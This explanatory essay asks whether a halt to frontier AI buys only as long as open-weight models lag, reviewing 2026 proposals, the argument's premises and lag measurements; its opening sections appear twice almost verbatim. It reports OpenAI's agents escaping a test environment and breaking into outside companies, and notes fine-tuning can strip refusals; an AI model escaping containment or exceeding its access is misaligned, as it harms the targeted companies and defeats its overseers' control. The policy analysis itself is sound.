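# Does a halt to frontier AI development buy only as much time as open-weight models lag behind?

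## What does the argument claim, and what is a halt meant to prevent?

A halt to frontier AI development is a voluntary or imposed stop to building AI models more capable than the best existing ones. The idea became widely known in 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, asking AI companies to pause for six months. In 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies, the chief executive of one of those companies and two members of Congress all proposed steps towards slowing or stopping the development of stronger models.

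A common objection to halting frontier AI development is that other developers would continue, particularly those who publish their models for anyone to download. On this view, a halt protects the world for roughly as long as those developers trail the leaders. Recent measurements of that lag range from about two to seven months.

### Closed and open weights

Today's large AI models are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs the network on enormous amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. The trained weights are stored as a set of files, and anyone with those files and enough hardware can run the model.

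Frontier models are the most capable models that exist at a given time. Most belong to a few US companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which keep the weights to themselves. Customers send requests over the internet, and the models run on computers the companies control. A company can therefore log requests, refuse some of them, close an account or withdraw a model altogether. In mid-2026, Fortune (2026) reported, users lost all access to Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks while the company complied with US export controls.

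Nobody could do the same to an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights. Copies sit on machines in many countries and can keep running without the developer's permission, even if the original download page is deleted. Anyone with a copy can also fine-tune it (train it a little further on new data), including to remove its refusals of dangerous requests. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in the company's July 2026 statement on the subject that guardrails and monitoring are very hard to apply to such models, and that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". Although nobody can shut down every copy centrally, some control remains, because the largest models need hardware that few individuals own and a hosting company can decline to run them.

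Amodei sells access to closed models, so he has a commercial interest in the question. He also calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and says that Anthropic has never advocated banning open-weight models. Much of the industry defends them more strongly. Four days before Amodei's colleagues and competitors published their own letter about slowing down, a group of companies led by Microsoft issued *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies that had signed it. The signatories argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders never see, that each of a handful of providers is a single point of failure, and that many independent researchers can find and repair the flaws of an open model. They may well be right about finding flaws, but a halt depends on being able to retrieve a model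 after somebody has found a serious flaw, and openness doesn't help with that.

### What a halt stops, and the proposals of 2026

During a halt, the leading developers build nothing more capable than the best model that existed on the day it began. That model's capability is called the frozen level here. Almost everything else continues. Existing models stay in use, companies keep building products on them, and published weights stay published. Chipmakers keep improving their chips unless the halt targets chips rather than training. Researchers keep looking for cheaper ways to train models. Developers who are behind the frontier and not bound by the halt, called followers here, also keep working.

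The terms of a real halt would determine how much of this it affected, and few people with power over the matter had proposed any until the events of summer 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the disclosure as one of several that year that pushed the industry's leaders towards a slowdown. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training.

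A week later, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* on his newsletter, thezvi. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They said they feared that AI systems will soon automate AI research, and that capabilities will then grow faster than people can understand or control them. They also wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

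In September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that calls for pacing rather than a halt. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to test and secure each one, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, and he insists that China must not overtake the United States in the meantime. He committed Anthropic to only one step regardless of what others do, which was to admit the evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that this step lets outsiders monitor Anthropic, and that the actual slowing depends on other companies and governments.

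Amodei went a little further on 30 November, when he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model (pretraining is the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he wrote in the same essay that US developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. The slowdown of a year or two that he hopes for would therefore outlast the lead he wants to keep, unless it also bound or hampered Chinese developers.

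The proposal closest to a true halt is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced on 3 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version generally counts AI as advanced if its training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one, until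 the department was fully staffed and had its safety rules in place.

Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, the next day. Both went to committee, and neither has become law. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described them as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats then won both chambers in November, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, find it still unclear what the new majority will do about AI. Unfinished bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. President Trump has resisted broad regulation of AI, and neither majority reaches the two thirds needed to override a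 veto.

### The argument, premise by premise

Suppose that a halt happened anyway. The argument that it would buy only a few months needs four premises.

1. The leading developers stop. From some date on, none of them builds a model above the frozen level.
2. The halt does not bind the followers.
3. The followers keep their pace, improving after that date as fast as they did before.
4. The followers keep publishing their weights.

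The conclusion is that a halt stops protecting anyone once it has lasted about as long as open-weight models lag behind the frontier, because by then anyone can download a model as capable as the best ones when the halt began, and soon afterwards a more capable one.

"Lag" here means the time since the frontier was at the level of today's best open-weight model. If the lag is four months, that model matches what the leaders had four months ago, and a follower that progresses as fast as the leaders did will need four more months to reach today's frontier. The argument thus uses a measurement of the past to forecast the catch-up time, which is how long the followers would need, from now, to reach the frozen level. Whether the lag predicts how much time a halt would gain is a separate question from how long the lag is.

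Some of the four premises are more secure than others. The first is partly a stipulation, since the argument is about what would follow if the leading developers stopped, but it has to cover all of them. While Anthropic was postponing its next training run, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, as Freedom Bunker notes. When one company stops alone, its closed competitors overtake it, and they are rarely more than a few months apart. The open-weight lag therefore has little to do with how long that company's restraint matters.

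Whether a halt binds the followers depends on its jurisdiction and thresholds, not on whether they publish their weights. A US statute would bind an American company that publishes its weights just as it would bind OpenAI, but it wouldn't bind a Chinese company, whether or not that company publishes. Developers anywhere could also keep working below the threshold. Nora Belrose, a critic of pauses, predicted in 2023 that companies would build models that fall outside the legal definition of "frontier" but use their size more efficiently. Sanders and Casar seem to have seen both gaps. Their bill allows the threshold to be revised yearly, and *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, lists international agreements and export controls among the means of stopping superintelligence elsewhere. So whether the first two premises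 hold depends on the kind of halt, and different kinds could buy very different amounts of time.

The argument rests mostly on the premise that the followers would keep their pace during a halt. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes a common intuition that if the United States slows down, China will continue at more or less the same rate until it takes the lead. The article disputes this, arguing that Chinese developers have moved faster because they were following American ones. If a good part of the followers' speed comes from the frontier itself, they should slow down when it stops. Whether they would depends on how much of their progress comes from learning from frontier models, whether ideas, researchers and training data would still reach them, and whether they have the computing power to catch up and then go further alone. The argument also assumes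 that the followers can both repeat what others have shown to be possible and go first themselves, which is a different task.

The argument also depends on trailing companies choosing to keep publishing their weights. A company that gives its weights away while it is behind may judge differently once it has the best model in the world, and its government may too.

### Who has made the argument

*Pause For Thought*, a post by Scott Alexander on the blog Astral Codex Ten, contains an earlier, related argument. Alexander reviewed a 2023 debate among people who all considered AI dangerous but disagreed about pausing it. Supporters of one position, the "surgical pause", would wait until just before dangerous AI arrives, because researchers who work on controlling AI learn more from advanced models than from weak ones. They would then pause for no longer than their lead. Alexander wrote that if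 the West is on the verge of dangerous AI and China is two years away, the right length of pause seems to be "1.9999 years".

The lead in that passage is over China, not over open-weight models. Alexander used its size to estimate how long a careful leading laboratory could halt, in theory without anyone else's agreement. The same arithmetic is the basis of the 2026 objection that a halt is not worthwhile because it would now gain only a few months. Alexander acknowledged the weak point of his own version, which is that nobody may know when the verge has come or how large the lead is. He also did not think that the lead limited every kind of halt. He could imagine a total stop, with tight control over computing hardware, gaining a few decades.

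Belrose was more pessimistic in the same debate. She argued that the lag limits how long a pause can last, because progress in countries that do not pause, as Alexander quotes her, "sets a deadline after which the pause must end". As those countries catch up, she argued, political pressure to lift the pause quickly grows, and a gradual, careful restart becomes harder.

By July 2026 a version of the worry was common in Washington and San Francisco. Axios reported that US developers and policymakers feared that a slowdown by the United States alone would cede the frontier to China, "where open-weight models are closing the gap". That month the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 had come close to the performance of the US frontier, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that its debut set off the industry's letter in defence of open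 weights. Axios compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be better off if all held back, but each loses by holding back alone. This fear is about who leads. It shares the premise that the followers keep developing, but it would be just as strong if every Chinese developer kept its weights secret.

The same reasoning would apply to safety work. Even if the leading companies had perfect methods for making their models safe and keeping criminals from using them, those methods would delay the danger by only a few months if an equally capable open-weight model then appeared without the safeguards. I think most safety researchers would answer that this goes too far, because trailing developers can copy safety methods as they copy other methods, and a few months' warning gives defenders time to fix some of the weaknesses that the next open-weight model could exploit.

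## What does the argument claim, and what is a halt meant to prevent?

A halt to frontier AI development means that developers stop, voluntarily or under compulsion, making AI models more capable than the best existing ones. The idea became widely known in 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, that asked AI companies to pause for six months. In 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies, the chief executive of one of those companies and two members of Congress proposed steps towards slowing or stopping the development of stronger models.

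A common objection to a halt is that others would carry on, particularly developers who publish their models for anyone to download. On this view, a halt protects the world for roughly as long as those developers trail the leaders, a lag recently measured at about two to seven months.

### Closed and open weights

Today's large AI models are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs the network on enormous amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. The trained weights are stored as a set of files, and anyone with those files and enough hardware can run the model.

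The frontier consists of the most capable models at a given time. Most of them belong to a few US companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which keep the weights private. Each company runs its models on computers it controls, and customers send requests over the internet. The company can therefore log requests, refuse some of them, close accounts or withdraw a model altogether. For example, Fortune (2026) reported that users lost all access to Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in mid-2026 while the company complied with US export controls.

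Nobody could do the same to an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. Copies sit on machines in many countries and keep working whatever the developer later decides. Anyone with a copy can also fine-tune it (train it a little further on new data), which can strip out the model's refusals of dangerous requests. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in the company's July 2026 statement on the subject that guardrails and monitoring are very hard to apply to such models, and that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". Some control remains, since the largest models need hardware that few individuals own and a hosting company can decline to run them.

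Amodei sells access to closed models, so he has a commercial interest here. He also calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and says that Anthropic has never advocated banning the category. Much of the industry goes further in defending them. On 24 July, a group of companies led by Microsoft issued a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, for which Willison (2026) counts 235 corporate signatories in *Open letters about AI development*. The companies argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders never see, that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure, and that many independent researchers can find and repair an open model's flaws. They may well be right about finding flaws, but a halt depends on being able to retrieve a model after someone finds a serious flaw, and openness doesn't help with that.

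### What a halt stops, and the proposals of 2026

The frozen level is the capability of the best model on the day a halt begins. The leading developers build nothing above it, but almost everything else continues. Existing models stay in use, companies keep building products on them, and published weights stay published. Chipmakers keep improving their chips, unless the halt also covers chips. Researchers keep looking for cheaper ways to train models. Developers behind the frontier whom the halt does not bind, called followers here, also keep working.

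How much of this a real halt would affect depends on its terms, and until 2026 few people with the power to influence one had proposed any. The events of that summer led more of them to do so. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes this as one of several disclosures that year that increased support for a slowdown. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training.

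"Pacing the Frontier", a letter from 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies, came a week later. Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* on his newsletter, thezvi. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They said they feared that AI systems would soon automate AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people could understand or control them. They also wrote that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

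In September Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Under his proposal, companies would keep training models rather than halt, but would take enough time to test and secure each one, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, and he insists that China must not overtake the United States in the meantime. The only step he committed Anthropic to taking regardless of what others do was admitting the evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that this lets others watch the company, but that whether development slows still depends on competitors and governments.

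Amodei has since gone a little further, announcing in an essay on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was meant to improve the model's security and its alignment, which is how reliably it pursues what its makers intend. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he also wrote in the essay that US developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept their speed, the year or two he hopes to gain by slowing down would use up that lead, which he wants to keep. He therefore wants to hamper them with export controls on chips and a crackdown on companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones.

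The proposal closest to a true halt is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced on 3 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI. Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version generally counts a system as advanced if its training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Until that department was fully staffed and had its safety rules in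 place, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system, or deploy one that was still unreleased.

Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, the next day. Both went to committee and neither has become law. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described them as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats then won both chambers in November, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) finds it still unclear what the new majority will do about AI. Unfinished bills lapse when the old Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. President Trump has resisted broad regulation of AI, and neither majority reaches the two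 thirds needed to override a veto.

### The argument, premise by premise

Suppose that a halt happened anyway. The argument that it would buy only a few months needs four premises.

1. The leading developers stop. From some date on, none of them builds a model above the frozen level.
2. The halt does not bind the followers.
3. The followers keep their pace, improving after that date as fast as they did before.
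4. The followers keep publishing their weights.

The conclusion is that a halt protects people only for about as long as open-weight models lag behind the frontier. After that, anyone would be able to download a model as capable as the best ones when the halt began, and soon afterwards a more capable one.

The lag is the time since the frontier was where the best open-weight model is now. If the lag is four months, today's best open-weight model matches what the leaders had four months ago. Catch-up time is how long the followers would need, from now, to reach the frontier frozen by a halt. It would also be four months if they covered the same ground at the leaders' former speed. Measuring the lag doesn't establish whether they would, so it doesn't settle how much time a halt would gain.

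The four premises are not equally secure. The premise that the leaders stop is partly a stipulation, since the argument asks what would follow if they did, but it has to cover all of them. Freedom Bunker notes that while Anthropic was postponing its next training run, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. When one company stops alone, the developers who overtake it are its closed competitors, so the open-weight lag has little to do with how long its restraint matters.

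Whether a halt binds the followers depends on its jurisdiction and threshold, not on whether their models are open or closed. A US statute would bind an American company that publishes its weights just as it would bind OpenAI, but it wouldn't bind a Chinese company. Developers anywhere could also keep working below the threshold. Nora Belrose, a critic of pauses, predicted in 2023 that companies would exploit this by building models that fall outside the legal definition of "frontier" but use their size more efficiently. Sanders and Casar seem to have seen both gaps. They provide for a yearly revision of the threshold, and the September announcement from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, lists international agreements and export controls among the means of stopping superintelligence elsewhere. So the first two premises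 depend on the kind of halt, and different kinds could buy very different amounts of time.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that the followers would keep their pace. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes a common intuition that if the United States slows down, China will continue at more or less the same rate until it takes the lead. The article disputes this, arguing that Chinese developers have been moving faster because they follow American ones. If a good part of the followers' speed comes from the frontier, they should slow down when it stops. Whether they would depends on how much of their progress they learn from frontier models, whether ideas, researchers and training data would still reach them, and whether they have the computing power to catch up and then go further alone. The argument also assumes that the followers can both repeat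 what others have shown to be possible and go first themselves, which is harder.

The argument assumes that the followers would choose to keep publishing their weights. A company that publishes its weights while it is behind may change its mind once it has the best model in the world, and so may its government.

### Who has made the argument

A similar argument appeared early on in *Pause For Thought*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten in which Scott Alexander reviewed a 2023 debate among people who considered AI dangerous but disagreed about pausing it. One position he described was the "surgical pause". Its supporters would wait to pause until just before dangerous AI arrives, because researchers who work on controlling AI learn more from advanced models than from weak ones. They would then pause for no longer than their lead over competitors. If the West is on the verge of dangerous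 AI and China is two years away, Alexander wrote, the right length of pause seems to be "1.9999 years".

The lead in that passage is over China and does not involve open-weight models. Alexander also treated its length as the time a careful leader could spend on a pause, which in theory the leading laboratory could do without anyone's agreement. The 2026 argument uses the same arithmetic as an objection, on the grounds that the lead is now a few months and a halt is therefore not worth the trouble. Alexander himself acknowledged the weak point of the surgical pause, that nobody may know when the verge has come or how large the lead is. He also did not think the lead limited every kind of halt. He could imagine a total stop, with tight control over computing hardware, buying a few decades.

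Belrose drew a more pessimistic conclusion in the same debate. On her account, the lag limits the length of a pause because, as Alexander quotes her, progress in countries that do not pause "sets a deadline after which the pause must end". She argued that as those countries catch up, political pressure grows to lift the pause quickly, and a gradual, careful restart becomes harder.

By July 2026 a version of the worry had spread among US developers and policymakers. Axios reported their fear that a slowdown by the United States alone would cede the frontier to China, "where open-weight models are closing the gap". The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 had just come close to the performance of the US frontier, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that its debut prompted the industry's letter in defence of open weights. Axios compares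 the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be better off if all held back, but each loses by holding back alone. This fear shares the premise that the followers keep developing their models, but it is about who leads, so it would be just as strong if every Chinese developer kept its weights secret.

The same reasoning goes too far when applied to safety work. It implies that even if the leading companies had perfect methods for making their models safe and keeping criminals away from them, those methods would help for only a few months if an open-weight model of equal capability then appeared without the safeguards. But followers can copy safety methods as they copy other methods, and Amodei himself mentions promising research on making open-weight models safer. A few months' warning also lets defenders fix some of what the next open-weight model could attack.

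### A ceiling on capability, or custody of it

In this debate, "protect" can mean two things. A halt might maintain a ceiling, so that no model anywhere exceeds the frozen level. Or it might preserve custody, so that the strongest existing capabilities stay with operators who can refuse a request or switch the model off.

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" fear systems that outgrow human understanding, and Sanders and Casar want to prevent superintelligence. Preventing either requires a limit on how capable models become. For misuse, it matters more whether a company can still cut users off. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while a defence would take years.

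Suppose the four premises hold and the lag is four months, a number chosen for illustration. The table labels each capability level by the month in which the leaders would reach it without a halt, so level 0 is the frozen level and level 4 is what they would reach in month 4.

| Months since the halt began | Best closed model, no halt | Best closed model, halt | Best open-weight model, either way |
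|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 4 |

The last column is the same with and without a halt because the example assumes that the followers keep their pace. If the leaders halt, level 4 first exists anywhere in month 8 instead of month 4, so the halt delays the ceiling by four months. It doesn't extend custody, because open-weight models reach the frozen level in month 4 either way, and anyone can then run the capabilities that a company could switch off in month 0. The halt also removes the company's advantage in month 4, when it would otherwise have a stronger model that defenders could use.

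A ceiling can also fail without any publication. Amodei suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and hands only to the Chinese military and security services. If such a developer is closer to the frontier than the best open-weight model, the open-weight lag overstates how long the ceiling would last. The lag understates it if followers can reach the frozen level but not pass it, because the ceiling would then hold long after custody was lost. A halt prolongs custody only if it slows the followers down or stops them from publishing their weights.

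## How far behind the frontier are open-weight models?

The four-month lag in the example above was illustrative, but it is close to one actual measurement. Other measurements range from about two to ten months, and researchers have estimated that a single model was anywhere from three to seven months behind. Most of the variation comes from which test researchers use and which dates they count between.

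### From a score to a number of months

Researchers measure the lag using scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks (such as mathematics problems or programming jobs) that many models have attempted. They take the best open-weight model's score, find the first closed model that reached that score, and count the time since that closed model came out.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag with the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. (The company's better-known Intelligence Index changes its tests between versions, so it is poorly suited to comparisons across years.) On 4 November 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 337 on the Progress Index. This was 64 days after the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the first publicly available closed model at that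 level.

On 3 December the same model was 93 days behind. Its score and the release date of Fable 5.1 hadn't changed, but 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model. The lag grows by a day each day until somebody releases a stronger open-weight model, and then it drops at once. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, had been out for only two days by 3 December, so Raschka's figure for it had risen only from 175 days at release to 177.

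The lag is therefore lowest on release days. If a developer published a new best open model every 90 days, and each was 64 days behind when it came out, the lag would climb from 64 days to 154 before each new release and average 109. Two people could correctly report lags of two months and three and a half months from the same history. Raschka's other release-day figures (71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1) need the same correction before they can be compared with an average.

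Because a halt could begin on any day of this cycle, the average lag is the better guide. The measured lag is longest just before the follower releases its next model, but it is misleading then because that model may be nearly finished.

### One scale from many benchmarks

No single benchmark can measure the gap over several years. Once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, the benchmark can't distinguish between them, and older models score near zero on a harder replacement. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, therefore combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

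The method resembles the way examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a number a, which describes how steeply scores on it rise with capability. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

which comes to 50% when the model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the scores on record.

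Suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty 130, a hard one has difficulty 150, and a is 0.1 for both (made-up values). A model with capability 140 should score about 73% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. A model with capability 150 should score 88% and 50%. If one model took only the easy benchmark and scored 88%, and another took only the hard one and scored 27%, the formula would give them capabilities of 150 and 140. It can therefore rank two models that never attempted the same questions. This works only because other models took both benchmarks, and their scores establish how much harder one is than the other.

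The formula depends only on differences, so Epoch AI had to choose the scale's zero point and unit. It seems to have done this by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Other models' scores can shift a little whenever Epoch AI adds results and repeats the fit.

Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate put the average lag of open-weight models at four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model so far and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It counted the time since that date as the lag.

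The estimated lag depends on how Epoch AI defined "significantly". Benchmark scores are noisy, so Epoch AI repeated the whole fit many times on random resamples of the scores (a bootstrap). It treated an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the repeats. This rule is generous, because an open model can score lower in as many as 95% of the repeats and still count as having caught up. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the strictly higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

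Kimi K2.6's measured lag depends on which rule is used. Moonshot published the model on 20 April 2026, and it scores 151.6. The first closed model to pass that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released on 18 November 2025, so under the strict rule Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind at release. If the bootstrap can't separate it from Gemini 3 Pro or from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models, which scored at most about two and a half points more, the lag at release falls to two and a half months. In that case, the closed frontier was clearly ahead only from 5 February 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex.

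The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI compares this to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, so a four-month lag seems oddly short. This is partly because Epoch AI applied the generous rule to the months but not to the points. The frontier also moves in jumps, so when an open model scores just above an old plateau, its measured lag is shorter by the full length of that plateau. Converting the 8 points into months at a steady rate gives a longer lag than Epoch AI's.

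Epoch AI's previous estimate, from October 2025, was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Its headline rounded this down to three. It also estimated a gap of 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. The estimate in months covered the period since January 2023 and averaged how long open models took to reach each capability level after closed models had, giving equal weight to levels rather than days. This leaves out the levels that no open model had reached yet, which tends to shorten the result. The lag also varied widely. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 only after about 14 months, whereas Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model for about seven weeks in the summer of 2024.

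Epoch AI describes the four-month gap it found in May 2026 as slightly larger than the one it found in October. But four months is well within the interval for the October estimate, and the two estimates used different methods, so they don't show that open models have fallen further behind. In 2024, Epoch AI put the gap at 5 to 22 months.

### Cyber capabilities and other skills

The lag in the skills that matter most for misuse may be longer or shorter than a single index of general capability suggests. Hacking is the best studied of these skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed ones.

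AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest suit a beginner with technical training, and the hardest are meant for people with at least ten years' experience in security. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

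The institute also used cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and wasn't at the cyber frontier even when it was new. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few of them. When an attack stalls, it is also unclear whether the model lacked the hacking skill or couldn't follow a long plan through.

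AISI combined these results to estimate a lag of 4 to 7 months. In its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. AISI warns that the newer figure doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, completed its own assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and likewise found the model's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6. It rated the model's overall capability on par with that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. So by CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the frontier on cyber and six months behind overall. In its full assessment, CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

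Epoch AI's figures, by contrast, show a longer lag in cyber than in general capabilities. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that in October 2026 GLM-5.3 scored where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier on the Cyber ECI, a version of Epoch AI's index for cyber capabilities. The general lag in May was four months. The models and dates differ, but because CAISI and Epoch AI disagree about which lag is longer, it isn't safe to assume that open models lag either more or less in cyber than elsewhere.

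Lyptus Research measured the hacking tasks that models can complete by how many hours they would take a human. As The Decoder reports, open models trailed by about 5.7 months on this measure. The task length had been doubling about every 5.7 months since 2024, so an open model could complete tasks roughly half as long as the best closed model could.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the institute's work on the subject, includes a test in which models look at photographs of half-built IKEA furniture and reason about the assembly. Open models trail by about seven months on this test. A lagging model can still do damage. The same list reports that in October 2026, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

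Estimates of how far GLM-5.2 lags the frontier depend on the measure used. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a chart on a personal website, uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and matches the model with GPT-5.4, for a lag of 3.4 months. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) ran coding, research and office tasks for the industry analysts SemiAnalysis and found that GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. CAISI's estimates are four and six months, and AISI's are four to seven, so the figures for this one model range from 3.4 to seven months.

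| Source | Date | What they compared | Lag, with uncertainty where stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | ECI, average by capability level since January 2023 | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1–5.3); 7 points (0–14) |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | ECI, daily average from 1 January to 28 May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the strict rule; 8 points (90% interval 7–11) |
| AISI | July 2026 | Short cyber tasks and simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
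| CAISI | July 2026 | Its own evaluations, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber ECI, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
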